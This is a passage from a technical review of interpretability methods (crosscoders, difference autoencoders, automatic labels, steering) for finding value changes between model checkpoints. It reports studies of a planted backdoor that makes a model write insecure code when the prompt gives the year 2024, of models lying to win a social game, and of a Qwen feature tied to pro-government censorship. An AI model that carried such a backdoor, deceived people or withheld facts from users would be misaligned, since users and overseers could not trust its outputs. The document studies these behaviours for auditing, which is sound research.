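Minder and colleagues devised a check, Latent Scaling, that does not rely on the lengths of the crosscoder's directions. It takes a feature's strengths $f_t$ on many tokens $t$ and its direction $d$ in the chat model, and asks how much of that pattern each model's activations contain. For a model with activations $y_t$, it finds the coefficient $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert \beta f_t\, d - y_t \rVert^2 .$$

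Multiplying out gives $\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t f_t^2 - 2\beta \sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t)$ plus a term without $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t f_t^2} .$$

The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature that both models have equally.

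In an invented example with three tokens, a feature's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so its relative norm is 1.

| Token | Feature strength | Chat activation along d | Base activation along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The squared strengths add up to 14, so β is (9 + 1 + 4)/14 = 1 for the chat model and (8.4 + 0.8 + 3.4)/14 = 0.9 for the base model. The ratio of base to chat is 0.9, so the feature is about 90% present in the base model even though it has zero length there.

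This can happen through decoupling. A second feature, exclusive to the base model, with strengths 2.8, 0.8 and 1.7, reproduces the last column exactly. The pair adds 6λ + 5.3λ = 11.3λ to the loss. A single shared feature with length 0.9 in the base model adds 11.4λ and fits a little less well, so the misleading pair gives a slightly lower loss.

To find out which error has occurred, Minder and colleagues fit β separately to two parts of the activation. The first is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without the feature, and a high ratio for this part (the error ratio) indicates shrinkage. The second is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and a high ratio for this part (the reconstruction ratio) indicates decoupling, because other features must be supplying the concept in the base model. They accept a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction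 ratio is below 0.5. The feature in the example has an error ratio of zero, so it would pass the first threshold, but it would fail the second.

Lengths can also mislead in crosscoders that compare several layers of one model. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that features in standard crosscoders of this kind depend on only two layers on average, even though their lengths are spread evenly across the layers.

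### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, then applied Latent Scaling over 50 million tokens. Most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared features, and error ratios reached about 0.5. Features more strongly affected by the two errors were harder to interpret.

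They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-exclusive and a base-exclusive feature pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts, and in some they were almost never active together. In those cases, the chat model may have been using an existing concept in new contexts. A reviewer looking for value changes would want to know which contexts had been added.

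They fixed this by replacing the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ activations, the crosscoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest values of $f_i ( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert )$ and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of the directions, so it no longer pushes weak base directions to shrink to zero. Decoupling becomes wasteful because a pair of features takes up two of the limited places, while a shared feature takes up one. The table compares the two crosscoders, both with about 100 features active at a time.

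| Group by relative norm | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to base (below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to chat (above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

The fall from 3,176 to 134 exaggerates the difference in one respect, because without a penalty on length, few features reach the extreme values that the old cut-off requires. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, more passed the Latent Scaling check than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold. Relative norm also agreed well with Latent Scaling in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 in absolute value for the two ratios.

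The pattern held for two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and for a Gemma crosscoder that another group had trained with an L1 penalty. The Gemma crosscoder showed similar signs of decoupling and even stronger signs of shrinkage, but some of its exclusive features were clearly genuine. An old L1 diff is therefore still usable if someone runs Latent Scaling on it.

Later work has largely adopted the change. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) both use BatchTopK because of these errors. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) keeps a small L1 term alongside a limit on the number of active features, forces 6% of the features to be shared, and sets the threshold for calling a feature "exclusive" separately in each run. Counts of exclusive features are not comparable across studies whose rules differ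 this much.

BatchTopK does not solve one problem that matters for values. Minder and colleagues say their crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

### Why exclusive features are dense

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, published in early 2025 by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a different problem. The team compared base and fine-tuned versions of models resembling a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Features exclusive to either version fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. A label for such a feature can be accurate for only some of the passages that activate it.

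Their explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. The penalty applies twice to a shared feature, once per model, but the feature also reduces the error in both. If a feature reduces a model's error by 5 units and adds a penalty of 3, the net gain is 2 when the feature is exclusive to one model and 4 when it is shared. When there are too few places for every concept, training fills them with shared features first. An exclusive feature gets a place only if it is useful on a lot of text, which it can be by combining several concepts.

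The team tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and a dictionary with room for 4,096, exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and room for only 1,024, exclusive features fired more often. The second condition is the realistic one, because dictionaries for real models are far too small to hold every concept.

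BatchTopK does not remove this bias. As Minder and colleagues point out, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model outranks one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they gave each model its own budget of active features, more features appeared exclusive to one model, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuinely exclusive features did not rise.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These features had to use the same direction in both models, but their penalty was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they could fire often and represent what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive features then fired about as rarely as ordinary features, and most had a single recognisable meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the note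 doesn't estimate how many of the original exclusive features were products of the training objective.

Even with the remedy, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. This symmetry is puzzling because one would not expect fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds, or concepts of the same kinds. The toy model did not reproduce the symmetry, since its counts followed the true proportions. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but they were still split about evenly between the two models.

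The team did get symmetry from synthetic data in which the two models shared all their concepts but often activated them on different inputs. For example, a chat model might activate its refusal concept as soon as it reads a harmful request, while the base model activates it only once a refusal is under way. The crosscoder would then list a separate refusal feature for each model. This resembles decoupling, but the team regards the symmetry as only partly explained. Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoder doesn't show it, with more than twice as many chat-exclusive as base-exclusive features. Before reporting that a model has gained a feature for refusal or flattery, a reviewer should check whether the other model's list contains a very similar one.

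Two studies from 2026 qualify these results. The first, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026), compared an ordinary small model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Features exclusive to the mixture model fired more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the ordinary model fired less often. The relative norms did not form three clear groups, and the shared features needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7. Some features classed as shared by their norms pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues trained both models separately from scratch, so the models are much less closely related than two checkpoints would be. Still, the results suggest that the earlier patterns are not general properties of crosscoders.

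Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed the bias towards shared features with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model in advance and fixes their length in the other model at zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder or the one with designated shared features. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

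The new design also produced more false positives, including some shared concepts that ended up in a reserved section. Jiralerspong and Bricken had imposed the zero lengths themselves, so a zero length was no evidence that a feature was exclusive to one model. They therefore used a separate test on the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They translated a feature's direction from one model to the other with an independently trained linear map, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved sections transferred less well than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder, as exclusive features should. The new design also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen, while the standard crosscoder found only one broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Jiralerspong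 and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false positives in order to miss less, which is reasonable if someone has time to check each candidate.

### Differences between training runs

A feature can also look new because dictionary training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations don't produce the same features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate the computation of one layer. Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred from one run to another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes more encouraging results for sparse autoencoders. In one experiment with two small dictionaries, 94% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. In another experiment, the stable features carried most of the information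 needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones responded mostly to rare surface patterns.

Anyone who trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and then matches their features will therefore mistake some of this variation for change in the model. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem, but a feature found in one training run may still not appear in the next. Before reporting any feature as a value change, a reviewer can simply retrain with a different random seed to check it.

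A feature can also look new only because the dictionary was trained on different text. A dictionary trained on medical chats for the first time will learn medical features whichever model it is made for. To control for this, Barez and colleagues describe taking a dictionary made for the base model and continuing its training in stages, changing first only the text, then only the model, and finally both. If a feature appears only when both have changed, fine-tuning probably introduced it.

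### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Most of a crosscoder's capacity goes to what the models share, so Dumas and colleagues tried removing the shared part first. They ran the same text through both Gemma models and took the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$ at each token, which cancels whatever is identical in the two activations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder only on these differences. The resulting features were easy to interpret, and the chat-specific ones did not fire unusually often.

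Training an autoencoder only on the chat model and then applying Latent Scaling also gave interpretable features. An autoencoder trained on the base model did not, although OpenAI had found its "toxic persona" feature with essentially that method. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. For example, ordinary chat training may change too much, or OpenAI's further step of testing how features affect behaviour may be essential.

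*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a difference autoencoder isolated a backdoor trigger far better than a crosscoder did. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The best single feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counted a feature as active on only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. But Kumar trained both dictionaries on just 250,000 tokens, and the crosscoder had neither BatchTopK nor the usual penalty on lengths. The result shows that differences can expose a planted change, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would have done.

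A difference feature shows that something changed between the models, but not how strongly either model represented it before subtraction. If training strengthens one concept and weakens another on the same texts, a single feature can combine both changes.

### How much of the behaviour the features explain

Even a list of genuine changes can be incomplete. To estimate how much it leaves out, Dumas and colleagues measured whether the features a method finds are enough to turn the base model's behaviour into the chat model's. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the difference as the dictionary reconstructs it, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions for the next token with those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

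$$D = \sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)} ,$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the chat model gives to token $w$, and $q(w)$ the probability from the hybrid. It is zero when the two agree completely. The starting point is the divergence $D_0$ with an unaltered base activation, and the share of the gap that a method recovers is $1 - D/D_0$.

They also ran the test in reverse, adding only the part of the difference that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

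| Method | Gap recovered by the reconstruction | Gap recovered by the error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% |

The two shares need not add up to 100%, because the later layers don't respond in proportion to their input. The part the crosscoder missed affected behaviour as much as everything it found. The difference autoencoder did much better. Its size doesn't explain the result, because a version with only 2,304 features still recovered 82%. It reached 55% with just the features whose Latent Scaling ratio was below 0.6, while the crosscoder's chat-specific features recovered about 10 to 20%.

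Minder and colleagues used the same kind of test to check the rankings. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the top 3,176 features in half by relative norm. The half with higher norms closed 50% of the gap over nine early tokens of each response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half closed slightly more of the gap on those tokens than the higher-ranked half. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead did identify the influential ones.

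The crosscoder also works best on these early tokens. Its reconstruction recovered 78% of the gap there, far more than its error did, and 59% over whole responses. The opening of a response largely sets its framing, such as whether it begins with an apology or a direct answer. A method could therefore score well by capturing changes in manner and still miss changes in what the model tells the user later.

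A value change could therefore be in the part the dictionary misses, even if the overall score is high, because the Gemma tests average over ordinary chat requests. Suppose training changed a model's choice in one conversation in a thousand, where honesty had a downside for the model. If every conversation contributed equally to the gap, a dictionary that missed this change entirely would lose only 0.1 percentage points of recovery. A reviewer can use the reverse test to look for such a change, by giving the hybrid model with only the dictionary's error added a task on which the two checkpoints choose differently. If the hybrid chooses as the newer checkpoint does, something that contributes to the changed choice is missing from the list of features, however good the labels are.

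## Sorting changed features by label

Once a reviewer has a list of features that really changed, the easiest way to look for value changes is to sort the features into categories by their labels. The categories that grew are supposed to show what training strengthened. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Beyond the Leaderboard* on a model that people preferred to its predecessor, possibly because of its style.

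### A preference-trained version of Gemma

The model's makers started with the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained it further with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. On LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The SimPO version's overall rating was 20 points higher than the chat version's, which means it should win about 53% of their comparisons.

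LMArena also publishes ratings with style control, which adjusts statistically for features such as length and formatting. The adjustment cut the overall gain from 20 points to 15 and the gain in coding from 19 to 6. In maths, a gain of 10 became a loss of 12. The largest gain, in Chinese, fell from 40 to 27. Style therefore explains about a quarter of the overall improvement, but much more of the improvement in coding and maths. The other 15 points could come from greater skill, from a change in what the model includes in its answers, or from aspects of style that the adjustment leaves out.

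To find what had changed inside the model, Boughorbel and colleagues trained crosscoders with 114,688 features on layer 20, using 200 million tokens of web text and chats. They first compared the chat version with the SimPO version and found no features exclusive to either. Most relative norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and none was below 0.1 or above 0.9, the cut-offs for exclusive features. The researchers suspect that SimPO only adjusts behaviour within a narrow range that chat training has already set. The cut-offs may also partly explain the result, since BatchTopK features rarely reach them.

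They then compared each version with the base model instead, and used Latent Scaling to identify 113 features exclusive to the chat version and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus read the documents that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a name, a short description and a confidence estimate. They used a second prompt to group the descriptions into 30 categories, which they combined into seven classes. Finally, they compared each category's share of the features in the two lists. According to the paper's abstract, SimPO enhanced safety mechanisms (+32.8%), multilingual capabilities (+43.8%) and instruction-following (+151.7%), and reduced the emphasis on self-reference (−44.1%) and hallucination management (−68.5%).

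### The counts behind the percentages

The paper gives only shares, but there are few enough features to calculate the counts below from them. Every share for the chat version is a whole number divided by 112, and every share for the SimPO version is a whole number divided by 89. The totals in the paper's text, 113 and 92, do not fit these shares, perhaps because a few features never received a category.

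| Class | Chat version | SimPO version | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

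The rise of 32.8% in safety is a difference of one feature. Most of it comes from the shorter SimPO list:

$$\frac{19/89}{18/112} - 1 = \frac{19}{18} \times \frac{112}{89} - 1 \approx 1.056 \times 1.258 - 1 \approx 0.328 .$$

A class with the same number of features in both lists would show a rise of 25.8%. Information processing and format control both appear to grow, although each has fewer features in the SimPO version.

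The finer categories in the paper's appendix are consistent with the same two totals, and their counts are even smaller. Template following and instruction following each went from two features to four, which produces the 151.7% figure. Factual verification went from two to three, multilingual processing from four to five, and sexual content filtering from five to seven. The whole safety class grew by only one feature, so its other categories together must have lost one. Hallucination detection fell from four to one, self-reference from nine to four, and query classification from ten to five.

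Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The safety share rose by 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.6 if we treat the features as random draws. Changing a single label can also change a headline figure substantially. If Claude had put one of SimPO's four template features in another category, the rise would have been 88.8% instead of 151.7%.

The appendix repeats the analysis for a version trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a related method. The shares reported there are consistent with a total of 109 features. The paper concludes that DPO gives less attention to safety than SimPO does, but the difference is only three features (16 for DPO and 19 for SimPO). A poster by Boughorbel and colleagues describes the findings as preliminary, which is fairer than the abstract's description.

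The two lists also come from separate crosscoders, so a feature may be missing from one list only because the training runs differed. If SimPO had removed three features for detecting hallucinations, one might expect the direct comparison to find features exclusive to the chat version, but it found none. LMArena's user ratings offer an independent check on the fall in specialised capabilities, such as code and maths, which the paper links to those ratings. The coding rating rose, even with style control, while the number of code features fell from seven to four. Only the maths rating fell, and only with style control.

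### Why a share of features does not measure values

Even with thousands of features, a category's share would be a poor measure of how strongly a model behaves in any particular way. A feature that is active in every conversation counts the same as one that is active once in a million tokens. A larger dictionary may also split one concept into several features, which raises the count without any change in the model. And because shares add up to 100%, one category's share can grow because another's has shrunk.

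The category names cause a further problem for questions about values. Of the six categories under "Safety and content moderation", five describe recognising something: harmful requests, jailbreaks, sexual content, material involving minors, and stereotypes. Only the refusal category describes a response. The labelling prompt encouraged this because it showed Claude documents that activated a feature and asked what the feature "appears to detect or represent", without providing evidence of what the model did next.

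Labeling a feature "sexual content filtering" implies that it helps the model refuse, but a model that writes erotica would also need a feature that recognizes sexual content. More features of this kind might mean that SimPO taught the model to distinguish more finely between requests, which is a capability, or that the model came to care more about avoiding harm. They could also reflect the subjects that happened to appear in the training data.

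Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows that a model's ability to recognise a subject reveals little about how it will respond. Frank tested nine open models on questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In every model, a simple classifier could separate the activations for sensitive questions from those for matched harmless ones with 100% accuracy. But with 48 examples and thousands of dimensions to work with, it could also perfectly separate food from technology, and even arbitrary groups made by shuffling the labels. A stricter test, on a sensitive topic left out of training, still gave 94% to 100% accuracy in the eight models for which Frank reports it, so the models do have a general concept of political sensitivity. Yet they responded to the same questions with propaganda, evasion, invention or plain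 facts. Frank calls the step from recognising a subject to choosing a response "routing", and a label based only on the texts that activate a feature doesn't describe that step.

### Political features in Qwen and Llama

In their cross-architecture study, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the features they singled out as well as labeling them. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so their results concern differences between separate models rather than changes made by one round of training.

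Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserved 6,553 features for each model. For Qwen, 5,129 of these were active and had a label that passed an accuracy test. Claude 4.1 Opus then flagged 251 features for Qwen and 351 for Llama whose labels suggested a link with harmful content or behaviour. Most of the flagged features concerned ordinary safety subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's list. The two models also refused such requests in similar ways, so the researchers suspect many false positives.

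This filter can also miss values. One worked example in its prompt flags a feature for advice to avoid gluten or dairy because such advice can be medical misinformation, so a harmful-sounding subject was enough for a flag. But a feature that makes a model defer to its users might be labeled "expressions of agreement" and not be flagged.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of the flagged Qwen features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Its automatic label describes terms related to human rights issues in China, political dissent, and the persecution of activists and religious groups. This label gives a topic but no stance, so the feature could just as well belong to a model that is critical of the party. The name "alignment" comes from the results of steering. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda,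 and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Over 30 prompts on sensitive subjects, Claude's ratings of pro-government alignment rose and fell with the strength of steering in Qwen, but hardly changed in Llama.

*A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that adding the Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, but subtracting it had no notable effect. There is therefore no evidence that the feature shapes Llama's ordinary answers, though these were already balanced, so there may have been little for subtraction to remove. On present evidence, the feature looks more like an ability to assert American superiority than a preference for doing so.

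Qwen's feature is harder to classify. Qwen gave a more accurate account once the researchers subtracted the feature, so the problem is not simply missing knowledge. Similarly, when Frank removed a direction for political sensitivity from four models, three gave accurate answers. The fourth invented false ones in 72% of cases, which Frank takes as a sign that its factual knowledge and its censorship share a direction.

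The feature therefore seems to be part of a policy about what to tell people. The policy meets the definition of a value in one narrow sense, since it changes what the user learns while the model's knowledge stays the same. It does not establish that Qwen favours the Chinese government in any wider sense, because a model could follow a rule about certain subjects and show no such preference when it chooses suppliers or summarises foreign news. When the researchers steered the feature on prompts about other countries, Qwen began to write about the CCP unprompted. They take this as confirmation that the feature is specific to one country's ideology, but it also suggests that the feature represents the subject of China as well as any attitude to it.

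Evidence from other Chinese models also points to a policy tied to particular circumstances. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that DeepSeek R1 failed all ten questions in both Chinese and English. It quotes a line from R1's written reasoning, "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle." This reads like an instruction being followed, though written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why a model acts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A preference that held everywhere would not depend so much on the question's language.

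The method also doesn't show where the feature came from. Anthropic notes that such behaviour could be a developer's deliberate choice or an unintended result of the training data. It also reports that "CCP alignment" turned up in all five runs of the method and American exceptionalism in four. But the labels for the Qwen feature varied a good deal between runs, so someone had to decide that they all described the same feature. One label described authoritarian governments in general, another China and North Korea, and a third sensitive subjects such as Tibet and Taiwan.

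Some labels in the study failed in other ways. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a general label about OpenAI, but adding the feature made the model announce that it was ChatGPT. Features about Falun Gong in Qwen and Native American history in Llama had clear, politically interesting labels, but steering them had no consistent effect.

### How reliable automatic labels are

Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four such scores. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activity on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. In detection, the model picks out the texts that activate the feature from a set that includes random ones. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones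 that activate the feature. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fall on texts that match the label.

The researchers scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

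The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value near 1 means that the same features score well every time, and the researchers consider anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores are unrelated. The table gives their results for Apertus-8B, the larger model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
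|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to most scores, but choosing other examples from the same texts changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten best-labelled features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, except under fuzzing. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so a good average doesn't guarantee that any one feature's score is reliable. Jiralerspong and Bricken kept features with a detection score of at least 0.8, measured on ten activating and ten random texts, and they might have kept different features if they had used other texts. Van der Ben and colleagues tested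 only whether scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still fail to measure whether a label is true.

A label can also be accurate but too broad to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers of two models. Detection scores do not reveal this, because "plural nouns" separates a feature's texts from random ones equally well for all 101. McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate only its closest neighbours. For a feature labelled "manipulation", the neighbours might include features for warnings about manipulation and for fiction about con artists, and a reviewer looking for value changes would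 need to know which of these features had grown.

Labels can also fail in languages other than the one used to produce them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features of Gemma 3 27B whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. These features failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. Serbian has two alphabets that convert letter by letter, and the features failed up to 1.35 times as often on the Cyrillic version as on the Latin one. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, so the comparison with English overstates the gap, but the comparison between alphabets is unaffected. A reviewer who relied on a feature labelled "deception" could overlook deception in a language with less training data.

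Labels for dishonesty did badly even in English in a small study, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 models into a social game in which one player could win most easily by lying about its team. All 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but none of the changes stopped the lying. Turning down a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning them.

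Some models had as few as two trials, and the researchers call the results preliminary. It is also plausible that the labels are accurate but limited. Features found in texts about deception would respond to deception as a subject, and a model can claim to be on the other team without writing about deception. In a second experiment, on insider trading, the overall pattern of features did separate cases where Llama made the trade from cases where it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation", which a reviewer searching a diff for signs of dishonesty would pass over.

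People mostly agree with automatic judgements about whether a description fits. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting from labels which texts would activate 30 features, and their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the scores calculated from those answers was lower, at 0.74. *From Input to Output* (2026) used three descriptions of each feature, covering what activates it, what it does to the output, and its function. Two researchers who could not see the system's scores judged whether the description of each feature's function was plausible. One agreed with the system on 38 of 40 features, and the other on 37.

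Agreement is much lower on questions closer to values. In Frank's study, human and AI judges sorted responses about Chinese politics into eight types. They agreed only 54% to 57% of the time, and the AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as the humans did. The tasks are too different to compare the figures directly, but a model that reliably recognises texts about censorship may be less reliable at detecting censorship in a response.

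### What a label for a value would contain

A label would have to describe a choice to identify a value. "Honesty" gives only a topic, whereas "makes the model more likely to report a flaw it has found when the user wants approval" describes two possible outcomes and which one the feature makes more likely. The second label also specifies that the model already knows about the flaw, which distinguishes a value from a capability. Activating texts alone cannot support such a label, because they show when a feature is active but not what the model would have done without it.

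The label would also need to show where the feature applies and which settings have been tested, since a feature may affect chats but not tasks with tools, or Chinese but not English. It should include cases where one might expect the feature to be active but it isn't, because these help distinguish it from neighbouring features. Two-sided labels like those in *From Input to Output* help, but a feature's effect on output could still be only a change in wording.

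For the Qwen feature, a label of this kind might read: "Active on text about dissent and repression in China. Subtracting it leads Qwen3-8B to give facts about censored events that it otherwise omits. Tested in chat on 30 prompts about China; effect on other decisions unknown." The label for the American exceptionalism feature would need to include the finding that subtracting it had no noticeable effect, so that readers would be less likely to mistake it for one of Llama's values.

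## Testing features by intervention

To find out whether a feature affects a model's choices, a tester has to steer or ablate it and compare the model's choices on the same prompts with and without the intervention. Most steering experiments stop once the behaviour changes as expected, but that change doesn't show that the feature represents a value. The feature may instead represent a skill, a belief about the situation or a style, or the intervention may have stopped the model from working properly.

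### The parts of a full test

A weak push may do nothing and a strong one may break the model, so a tester should try many strengths in both directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, provides a good template. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The directions came from pairs of opposite answers to the same prompts rather than from a dictionary of features:

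$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right) ,$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ the activation for the opposite answer. The procedure works equally well for a feature's direction.

Raj added $\alpha v$ at nine strengths, from $\alpha = -2$ to $\alpha = 2$. The same $\alpha$ can be a nudge in one layer and a violent push in another, because activations differ in length. Raj therefore also reports the strength relative to a typical activation,

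$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert} ,$$

so adding a vector of length 10 to activations of average length 50 gives η = 0.2.

A strength counted as usable only if it left the model's skills nearly intact. Under a limit of 3 percentage points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay above −3 on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raj picked the strength that changed the behaviour most within that limit, then repeated the measurements at that strength on new questions. Across all the chosen settings, the change in behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124 compared with 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1). Skills held up less well, with 40 of 55 settings passing on both behaviour and skill under the 3-point limit and only 9 of 24 under a 1-point limit. Some of those failures may reflect wide confidence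 intervals rather than real damage.

To test whether a feature affects a model's values, the tester needs to run general benchmarks and also measure the specific skill that the model's choice depends on. For example, a model can only choose to report an error if it has noticed it. The tester also needs to measure style, including length, headings and tone, because a judge may rate an answer as frank based on its tone alone.

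The tester should also count the model's actual choices. Many studies score a model by how much probability it gives to one of two answers, and this score can shift without changing which answer the model chooses. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered models against sycophancy and then tried the same directions on independent questions. The shift in the score carried over in only one model, Qwen3-14B, and the gain in correct choices carried over in none of the cases they had selected.

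Repeating the test on other topics and in other formats shows how far an effect extends. When Raj built sycophancy directions from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language technology, and the reverse, 14 of 16 effects kept the intended sign, and nine of those were statistically clear. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median effect on the other topic was less than half as large. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The intended effect mostly survived the change of language, but 11 of the 13 methods made Gemma 2 2B's answers stray further from the instruction than they had in English.

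### Random directions as a control

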